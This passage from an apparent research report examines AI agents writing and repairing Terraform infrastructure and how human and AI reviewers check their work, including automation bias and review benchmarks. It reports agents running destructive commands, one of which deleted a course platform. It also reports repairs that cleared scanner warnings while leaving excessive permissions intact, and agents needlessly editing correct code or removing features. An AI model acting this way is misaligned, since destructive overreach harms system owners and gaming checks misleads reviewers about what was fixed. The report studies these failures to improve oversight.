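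Across all the agents, 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again passed, compared with 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. A repaired service might answer requests but lose its new settings at the next restart. None of the five checks in the table would reliably reveal this, nor would a quick look at the running service.

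Gao and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' logs for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or about one in 600, including some destructive shortcuts. Even this low rate matters, because a single command deleted Grigorev's course platform. An agent that runs hundreds of commands a day with administrator rights needs the barriers described earlier, even if its average score is high.

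### Security as a separate property

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested whether models that write valid Terraform also write secure Terraform. In May 2026, they gave seven models 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks, and collected 510 configurations from each model. Three of the models were commercial, including GPT-5.4, and four were smaller open models, three of which IaC-Eval had already covered in 2024.

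GPT-5.4 wrote valid files most often, in 85.3% of cases, but only 73.1% of those files produced a plan. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote valid files in 80.4% of cases, and 88.5% of those produced a plan. Plans usually failed because a variable had no value, which an engineer can fix in a minute.

The security results followed neither ranking. When the instructions spelled out the scanners' requirements, 92.5% of Claude's valid configurations passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 16.4% and 1.4%. Without security instructions, none of the three commercial models' valid configurations passed Checkov. Vargas and colleagues conclude that validity, a working plan and security are partly independent, but acknowledge that seven models are too few for a formal test.

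The Checkov results look worse than they are. A configuration passed only if it failed no checks, and the most common failures included missing event notifications and having no second copy in another region, neither of which lets an intruder in. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that templates from the older models they tested satisfied 75.3% of the individual security policies, but only 8.4% of the templates passed every policy that applied. A team that blocks changes on every Checkov finding would hold up nearly everything an agent writes, and people would probably learn to override the blocks. Blocking only on a short list of findings, such as public databases and unrestricted permissions, seems more useful.

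Scanners can also help the agent correct its own work. After one revision based on the scanners' output, the share of GPT-5.4's configurations that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%.

### Repairs that clear the warning and leave the problem

An agent given the scanner's output may remove the warning without fixing its cause. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three models on repairing 96 flagged Terraform configurations each, some with planted defects and others from real projects. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cleared the targeted warning in 83.3% of its repairs, but only 10.4% of the repaired configurations had no warnings at all.

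The researchers then manually judged the repairs whose plans they could compare with the originals. All 23 of Gemini's repairs to planted defects were genuine. Of its 14 repairs to real projects, ten stopped the scanner from flagging the weakness but did not fix it. The same was true of nine of GPT-4o's 14 repairs and eight of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.

In one case, a storage policy applied to every resource, which AWS writes as an asterisk. The model split the policy into two parts, naming specific resources in the first but keeping the asterisk in the second, so the program using the policy had as much access as before.

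This is weak evidence about how often such repairs happen. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved a single Checkov rule. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a rule against unrestricted permissions, but Vargas and colleagues list the same identifier as a rule about network logging, which casts some doubt on the classification. The researchers also found no false repairs among 31 they judged in real projects, after adding parts that Terraform needed to make a plan. The models are old, and their instructions named the warning to clear without explaining its purpose.

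The scanner accepted a repair that left the permission in the storage policy. When an agent repairs a permission, someone should compare what the program could do before and after the repair, because the warning going away doesn't show that the permission was fixed.

### Agents' changes in real projects

Researchers choose benchmark tasks, and a model's score on them may not reflect how agents perform in projects that people maintain. The largest study of those projects, by Barrak and colleagues, covers 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened in 49,241 GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026.

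They first had to work out who had written each pull request, because many developers submit an agent's work under their own names. They labelled a pull request "disclosed" if an agent's account opened it or its description carried an agent's signature. They then searched every commit, or saved step of work, in the remaining pull requests for traces such as the footer "Generated with Claude Code", and labelled the pull requests with a trace "silent". From the rest, they set aside those opened by accounts that GitHub marks as bots, which mostly update software versions, and counted everything else as human.

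Bots opened 32.9% of the pull requests that would otherwise have been counted as human or silent-agent work. Maintainers merge only about half of bot pull requests, so including them would have made people's merge rate look much lower.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
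| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, but a slightly lower rate than people in the same repository. This is because developers use them mostly in projects with high merge rates. In repositories with silent-agent work, maintainers merged 86.2% of people's own pull requests, against 75.6% elsewhere. The comparison in the last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month.

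Disclosed agents may do worse because maintainers look harder at work they know a machine wrote, or because no developer checked it first. The merge rates for GitHub's Copilot fit either explanation. Maintainers merged 86.6% of its pull requests when a developer submitted the work and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. Developers presumably discard some of the agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and the merge rate doesn't include that review.

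Agents' pull requests were also about four times as large as people's. A reviewer would have far more to understand before approving one, even if each line were as good as a person's.

Barrak and colleagues compared quality more directly by matching 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository, at most 90 days apart. All of them changed AWS infrastructure through Terraform. The researchers looked for six "sustainability smells", which are signs of waste or poor upkeep such as oversized servers or logs that nobody deletes. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. Given the statistical uncertainty, agents' odds of introducing one could be anywhere from 17% lower to 25% higher than people's.

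Most of the smells were configurations without a shared place for the state file, the same weakness that left Grigorev's state file on his old computer. The six smells don't include open ports, excessive permissions or plain errors, so agents that were about as tidy as the people they worked beside may not have been as safe. Agent work that left no trace was also counted as human, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

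### Delegate, targeted review and further evidence needed

Barrak and colleagues also sorted the changes by kind and proposed which kinds a team might hand to agents. They started by comparing silent agents' merge rates with people's in the same repository. They treated acceptance as comparable if the data ruled out the agents' rate being more than five percentage points lower.

Kinds of change with comparable acceptance went into the "targeted review" group if at least 15% of agents' changes broadened permissions or might destroy stored data, or if at least 5% introduced a smell. Otherwise, they went into "delegate". Kinds that maintainers merged clearly less often went into "further evidence needed".

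| Kind of change | Merge difference from people | Broadens permissions | May destroy stored data | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing settings | −0.6 points | 10.4% | 7.5% | Delegate |
| Fix a fault | −1.2 | 11.9% | 4.2% | Delegate (tentative) |
| Format the text | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Delegate (tentative) |
| Create new infrastructure | −0.7 | 10.5% | 2.5% | Targeted review |
| Extend an existing module | −0.4 | 24.1% | 5.6% | Targeted review |
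| Migrate to another platform or tool | +0.8 | 12.3% | 25.3% | Targeted review (tentative) |
| Restructure the files | +0.1 | 2.0% | 15.2% | Targeted review (tentative) |
| Remove resources | −2.3 | 1.7% | 27.9% | Targeted review (tentative) |
| Upgrade versions | −11.6 | 1.1% | 3.4% | Further evidence needed |
| Write documentation | −6.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% | Further evidence needed (tentative) |
| Write tests | −9.6 | 0.3% | 0.6% | Further evidence needed (tentative) |

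New infrastructure is in the middle group because smells appeared in 39.4% of agents' creations and 39.8% of people's. Removals are also in that group, although there was too little data to show that acceptance was comparable.

The paper calls its thresholds exploratory. They were chosen after the results were known, and nobody has tested whether they separate safe changes from dangerous ones. The groups also don't apply to disclosed agents, whose work maintainers merged less often for nearly every kind of change.

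The figures for destroyed data are tentative. A language model assigned the labels, and people checked them on a sample with only three destructive changes. The model also read the edit rather than Terraform's plan, so it could easily have missed a replacement like the one the encryption line causes.

"Further evidence needed" doesn't necessarily mean "dangerous". Of the ten rejected upgrades by silent agents that the researchers examined, automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. For documentation and tests, the language model had mislabelled 13 of the 20 rejected pull requests that the researchers checked in each category.

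The most serious limitation of merge rates is that they measure acceptance, and a maintainer may accept a change without reading it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025, including ones in which an agent changed both an application and its deployment files. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of these were merged without review by anyone else, half of them in under 31 minutes. Even among contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. A high merge rate can therefore come from good work or from a lack of review, and a team can't tell which from the merge data.

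### Changes with evidence for lighter review

Formatting changes are the best candidates for lighter review, mainly because a team can verify them. If only the layout of the files has changed, Terraform's plan should show nothing to do, and an automated rule can let the change through on that basis. The GitHub data also support lighter review, but only weakly, because formatting is a tentative category in that dataset.

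Modifications to existing settings have the next strongest case for lighter review, followed more tentatively by fixes. Maintainers accepted both kinds of change from agents about as often as from people, and the agents' changes rarely introduced smells. But the label alone doesn't justify skipping approval. For example, the line that encrypts the order database is a modification, and it would delete every order. About one in ten of agents' modifications also broadened permissions. The evidence supports lighter review only for a modification whose plan updates resources in place and doesn't change permissions, and a program can check both conditions.

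For the other kinds of change, the table is more useful as a guide to what a reviewer should look for. Nearly a quarter of agents' extensions broadened permissions, and permissions are also where GPT-4o did worst in Jouini's tests. Extensions therefore need a reviewer who understands the access being granted. About a quarter of migrations and removals might destroy stored data, so these need approval on the final plan. New infrastructure mostly needs an automatic check for a shared state file, which Barrak and colleagues recommend whether a person or an agent wrote the change. It also needs a person's attention if it grants access. There is no evidence against agents' upgrades, but too little in their favour to justify relaxing review.

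A change that passes every check may still not be what someone asked for. In a lighter review, the reviewer can still compare the few changed values in the plan with the original request. This takes about a minute and would catch a database set to keep its backups for one day instead of 14.

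## Automation bias among code reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead a reviewer to follow the machine's wrong advice (which psychologists call an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). If a coding agent has written a tidy change and a review agent has found nothing serious in it, the reviewer may feel that the checking is already done and skip comparing the plan with the original request.

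Grigorev's decision to let his agent run "terraform destroy" looks like an error of commission, because he accepted an explanation that seemed logical but was wrong. A reviewer would make an error of omission if they read a review agent's two comments about variable names, had the names fixed, and overlooked an open database port that the agent hadn't flagged. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is no wrong comment for the reviewer to check.

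The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that code review is especially prone to automation bias. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand have to understand it to make progress, but reviewers can approve an AI-written change that has passed its automated tests while mistakenly believing they understand it. AI-written code also tends to look plausible even when it is wrong. Spinellis bases this argument on general psychology, not on measurements of code reviewers.

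In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), its disuse (relying on it too little) and its abuse (automating a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result). Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, apply this to code review, where over-reliance means approving plausible code without enough scrutiny and under-reliance means rejecting useful code despite good evidence. A 2012 review of research on computer decision aids in medicine, by Goddard and colleagues, found that clinicians sometimes gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This finding makes automation bias among code reviewers likely, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, because the tasks differ. A clinician typically weighs one suggestion about one patient, whereas a reviewer may have to search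 hundreds of lines for a fault that nobody has pointed out.

### One missed fault and its possible causes

Suppose an agent opens a pull request that lets a new reporting tool read a shop's exported orders. The permission contains an asterisk where it should name one storage location, so the tool can read everything the shop stores. A review agent comments only on two variable names. An engineer has the names corrected and approves the change, and a colleague notices the asterisk a week later.

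This looks like automation bias, but it has at least four other possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the engineer did | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Took the review agent's silence as a sign that the permission was fine | Similar engineers find the asterisk more often when they can't see the agent's comments |
| Complacency | Stopped checking permissions after months without a problem | Engineers miss the asterisk more often after a long run of faultless changes |
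| Justified trust | Relied on an agent that rarely misses such faults, and spent the time on a riskier change | The agent catches more permission faults than the engineers do |
| Overload | Skimmed the change because 30 others were waiting | The same engineers find the asterisk on a quiet day, with the agent's comments still visible |
| Lack of skill | Read the line without knowing what the asterisk allows | Engineers can't explain the line even with plenty of time and no AI comments |

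The most useful test is to give the same change to similar engineers, under the same workload, with the agent's comments hidden. If more of them find the asterisk, the comments caused some of the misses. If they do no better, overload or lack of skill becomes more likely, and giving them more time would help distinguish the two.

Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and researchers don't always separate them. In this report, complacency means that people gradually check a system less while it works well. This may also happen to someone who answers an agent's permission requests all day. Automation bias, by contrast, can affect people the first time they use a tool.

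An engineer's behavior alone doesn't show whether their trust in an agent was justified, because that also depends on how reliable the agent is. If two engineers behaved identically, but one's agent missed one fault in a thousand and the other's missed one in three, only the first engineer's trust would be justified. A single missed fault therefore doesn't show that anyone trusted a machine too much.

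The engineer may also have trusted the review agent to comment on everything that matters, or trusted the coding agent to write sound code. The second kind of trust can occur without any AI review. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

### Relying on an AI reviewer

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the most direct experiment. They planted 48 faults, ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic, in 12 small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine developers with a median of ten years' programming experience then carried out 72 reviews. They started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but told the developers that an AI had produced it. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments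 they received and add their own.

| Result | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

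GPT-4's help led developers to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including one that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they were complete, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviews slow people down. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests that also found no saving, and the average pull request took longer to close.

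It is less clear whether the experiment shows automation bias. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from those reviews ended up with about 50%, so they added very little. Developers who started from scratch also found about half. If the faults GPT-4 found had been independent of the ones people find, the two together should have found roughly 71%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to developers concentrating on the lines GPT-4 had marked. Those developers' comments covered a smaller range of lines, which supports this explanation.

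But GPT-4 may have found only the easy faults, which the developers would have found anyway. In that case, its review would add little even if the developers searched as hard as ever. The sample was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted fault was almost zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to roughly doubling them.

The narrower range of lines matters most for teams that require two reviewers. The second reviewer is useful largely because they look in different places from the first. If both start from the same AI review, they will probably look in many of the same places and miss many of the same faults.

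The experiment provides less evidence about whether developers follow wrong advice. They kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but the researchers planted no false comments, so keeping an issue wasn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-4 is also an old model. A better review agent would increase the number of faults found, but it wouldn't necessarily make people search more carefully for the faults it misses.

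An AI's explanations might help people judge its advice. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested this with 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working developers. Each person judged nine real code changes, each with a GPT-4o recommendation to accept or reject it. Three recommendations had no reasons, three had a list of reasons, and three had both a list and explanations attached to particular lines.

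People trusted the AI most when it gave line-by-line explanations, rating it 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the list of reasons and 3.4 for the bare recommendation. But they agreed with it most often when they saw only the list of reasons, in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the line-by-line explanations and 67% for the bare recommendation. The researchers suggest that the line-by-line explanations gave people more to object to. All the written comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from people who had seen those explanations.

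The difference between 77% and 89% was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A programming error also paired some changes with some kinds of explanation more often than intended. More importantly, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so anyone who disagreed with it was counted as wrong. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice, a question Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues leave to future work. How often code reviewers follow an AI reviewer's wrong advice is still largely unknown.

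### Relying on an AI author

People seem to look at code for longer when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to follow 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each part carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the result.

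Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage, but the label made almost no difference on the shortest passages. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps participants' eyes made across the code, because people who read closely tend to make shorter jumps. The jumps were the same length with or without the label, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

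The extra time may have come from reading the prompt rather than from suspicion. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, some by going back and forth between the two. The researchers had also put faults into the files but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time improved the reviews.

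An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, measured whether people accepted faulty code. In it, 385 developers accepted or rejected a code revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In an older experiment with 37 students, Huang and colleagues found that people were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-written. Neither experiment suggests that an AI label makes reviewers more lenient.

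These experiments test only the effect of the label. Real AI-written code may also make reviewers less careful because it is neat, conventional and well commented. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions, some with comments and some without. Programmers used more of the AI's code when it had comments, whatever their expertise. Comments don't make code more correct, but they may help a reader understand it, so using more of the commented code wasn't necessarily a mistake.

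Practitioners often describe the same worry. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Some developers wrote that polished code makes reviewers less careful, while others said they had learned to read AI code as they would the work of an overconfident junior colleague. Agarwal and colleagues built a testable theory from these accounts but didn't test it, and many of the articles come from companies with a commercial interest.

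Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI's work less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving it. If they were still unsure about a change, 43.9% would block it if an AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a person had.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about their use of AI code. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and almost all had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. More experienced respondents tended to read more carefully, though the link was modest. Respondents were checking code for their own use, and the survey didn't ask how often they had accepted subtle bugs from colleagues. The eye-tracking results are also a reason not to rely too much on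 what people say about how carefully they review.

### Whether reviewers wave agents' code through

There is good evidence that many agent-written changes get no recorded review, which is one part of the common claim that reviewers approve AI-written code without checking it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, and found no review for 61.4% of them. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI systems.

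When the comparison is limited to repositories for which the researchers also had pull requests by people, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5% of people's. At least one person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' work therefore seems to be due to the projects in which agents are used.

About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. A raw count of human comments therefore overstates how thoroughly people reviewed agents' work.

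Acceptance rates are also evidence against the idea that reviewers approve everything. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One of these studies compared pull requests that the same developers had submitted to the same projects with and without Claude Code, and still found a gap. Barrak and colleagues also found lower acceptance for infrastructure changes that openly came from agents. But if agents submit more faulty work, reviewers could reject more of the agents' changes and still approve more faulty ones.

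*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that scrutiny declines. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. On average, each person approved 30.1% of changes in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

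Approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The typical agent-written change didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers get used to agents' work and check it less. This would be complacency as defined above. They also consider that reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, or that growing backlogs may have pushed them towards approval.

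The fall in comments may not reflect habituation. Reviewers mostly comment when they see something to improve, so they would also comment less if the agents' code got better. The agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found the same effect of experience after allowing for the size of each change, but it also draws on AIDev, so it isn't independent confirmation.

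The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have had longer queues, which would fit overload, but the delay doesn't show how long they spent reading. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved fewer than half of the changes. In the rest, they requested changes or commented without approving.

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. In their GitHub data, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Both trends could be real, since more of the agents' changes may now get a human reviewer while reviewers approve them more readily.

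The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, and the corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging approval, since a developer who asked for a change has already formed a view of what it should do and may want it merged.

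There is good evidence that much agent-written code reaches the shared codebase without independent review, and some evidence that regular reviewers become more approving. There is no good evidence that reviewers miss more faults in agents' code than in people's. To show that, researchers would need to know which faults the code contained, and they did not have that information in any of these field studies.

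### Skill is a separate problem

A reviewer who doesn't understand the code may miss its faults without being biased. AI could make this more common if engineers who use it learn less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested whether they do. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them, and then took a quiz. Only some had an AI assistant for the tasks.

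According to Anthropic, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill most relevant to noticing faults in review. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little to gain from the result.

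The trial is evidence about skill, because the quiz tested what people had learned, not whether they would accept wrong advice. It suggests that people learn less when an AI helps them. But because it covered one session with an unfamiliar library, it isn't evidence that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

How people use the AI may matter more than whether they use it. Engineers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who handed the coding over to it scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn.

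The average effect differs across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised people's later unassisted scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. Again, people who asked for explanations did better than those who had the AI write for them. The same survey reports trials totaling 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unassisted work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

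A team that relies on human approval needs different responses to automation bias and to a reviewer's lack of knowledge. Hiding an AI's comments may help a biased reviewer who understands permissions, but it won't help one who doesn't know what an asterisk in a permission allows. It might make that person's review worse by removing the only warning they would have had.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

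Researchers have suggested several ways to reduce over-reliance, but they have tested few of them on people reviewing code.

The suggestion closest to the experimental evidence is to review the change before seeing the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend it because the comments can't direct the reviewer's attention during that first review. Any problems the reviewer finds then also stay in the review. However, the experiment compared starting from an AI review with having none, so it didn't test this order directly. This order also takes longer than a manual review, because the reviewer does a full manual review and then reads the AI's comments.

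Developers may not like reviewing code without seeing an AI's assessment first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two pull requests each. An AI assistant started one review with a summary and possible concerns, and only answered questions in the other. Most developers preferred the AI to go first, especially when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

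Existing comments can also help reviewers find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, as they did in an experiment with 85 participants that Tufano and colleagues summarise. Reviewers should therefore still see the AI's comments. Reviewing the change first takes extra time, which is best spent where a missed problem would do serious damage. The order hardly matters for a change to a label, but for one that grants permissions or replaces a database, the reviewer could read the final plan and write down any concerns before opening the AI's review.

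Planting faults is mainly a way to test for automation bias. A team puts a known fault into a pull request and records whether the reviewer catches it. The study of habituation lacked this measure. If reviewers approve more of an agent's work but still catch as many planted faults as before, their growing trust may be justified. If they catch fewer, they are probably checking less.

Teams should expect reviewers to miss some planted faults. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who didn't have the complete review found every planted fault in only 12 of 48 reviews, although they knew they were taking part in a study. None of the studies described here tested whether planted faults make people more careful afterwards. With infrastructure code, the team also has to make sure nobody can apply the faulty change, for example by blocking its deployment before the review starts.

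Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes, and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. They tested neither proposal. Rotation sends changes to people who know the system less well and will probably need longer to review them. Rechecking a few approved changes seems safer, since it leaves the first review with someone who knows the code.

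The case for smaller changes is somewhat stronger. Developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more wrong code when it was complex. Fregnan and colleagues found in an experiment with 106 participants that people were more likely to notice a bug if the file containing it came early in the review. This suggests that attention fades over a long change, which matters because agents' infrastructure pull requests tend to be much larger than people's.

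Neither experiment tested what happens when a team splits a large change into smaller ones. Splitting doesn't reduce the total amount to read, so it won't solve overload. It can also hide a fault that appears only when two parts are combined. One pull request might give a reporting tool access to customer data, and the next might open the tool to the public, and each could look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that one. Someone still has to review the combined result before it goes live.

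Finally, a team can require the reviewer to run the change. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they give this more priority when an AI has written the code. Running the change partly addresses Spinellis's concern, because a reviewer who has misunderstood the code may get a result they didn't expect. None of the experiments compared reviewers who ran the code with reviewers who only read it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

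For infrastructure, running the change means a trial deployment where possible. A successful trial doesn't rule out an open port, because a database with an open port still works. A successful run is also a machine's output, and a reviewer can give it too much weight. The reviewer should therefore also try something that ought to fail, such as connecting to the test database from outside the company's network.

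## How many faults AI reviewers find

When a review agent reports no faults, trusting that result is reasonable only if the agent rarely misses serious ones. In a large benchmark from October 2026, the best agent found 71.9% of known bugs in open-source projects, but agents did worse on company code. How useful such a figure is depends on what the researchers counted as finding a bug.

### Measures of review quality

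Suppose a team tests an agent on pull requests containing 20 known bugs, and the agent's comments identify 14 of them. Its recall, the share of known bugs it finds, is 70%. But if the agent reports a bug in the eleventh of twelve comments, a busy engineer may never read it. Researchers therefore often count only the bugs an agent reports in its first few comments, such as the first five.

An agent that objects to everything would have perfect recall, so a fair test also counts false alarms. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with five attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code every time. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of its attempts and removed the feature in the other 20%. When the agents also received a report from an automated checker that listed nothing to fix, they left every change alone.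 The instruction to fix things probably encouraged the edits, so agents that only write comments may do better.

Developers can find an agent's comments useful even if it misses most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests that each contained a known defect. Language models acting as judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it identified only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that only asked its developers whether they liked the comments might keep using the tool without noticing that it misses most bugs.

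Many older benchmarks compare an agent's comments with those that human reviewers wrote about the same change. This is a poor standard because an agent gets no credit for reporting a bug that the human reviewer missed. People also disagree about which comments are best. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, had four judges rank comments by ChatGPT-3.5 against the three most popular human answers to 280 requests on a code review forum. The judges tended to prefer the AI's comments, even to the answers that the requesters had accepted. Scoring the AI by how closely it matched the accepted answer would therefore have penalized comments that the judges preferred. But the AI's polished English may have swayed the judges, so their preference isn't a reliable standard either.

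### How CRBugBench works

The October benchmark, CRBugBench, avoids this problem by starting from bugs that people confirmed and fixed. It comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, whose authors mostly work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and its Copilot agent. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 popular open-source projects and 800 more from two very large repositories at one company.

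Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that a reviewer caught before the merge. The researchers searched old review discussions for comments that pointed out a bug and led to a fix, and took the version of the code that the reviewer had commented on.

The other half use bugs that people found only after the merge, so the researchers had to work out which change had introduced each one. They looked at the lines that were changed or deleted by the pull request that fixed the bug. Git, which records the code's history, shows which earlier change last touched each line. The researchers chose the earlier pull request that accounted for the largest share of those lines.

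This method can blame the wrong change, because Git identifies the most recent change to a faulty line even if that change only tidied it up. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each change had introduced the bug, which removed 37% of the candidates. They also inspected 40 finished tasks by hand and judged that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

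In each task, the agent gets the project as it stood before the change, along with the change's code, title and description. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. It can read and run the code, and it lists its findings with the most serious first. Three language models from different companies then compare each finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether they match. Their decisions agreed closely with people's on a sample of 40 reviews.

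### What the agents found

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, averaged 47.7% across the two kinds.

| Model | Caught by people before merge | Found by people only after merge | Both kinds, first finding only | Findings per review | Cost per review |
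|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42.3% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 38.8% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 36.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

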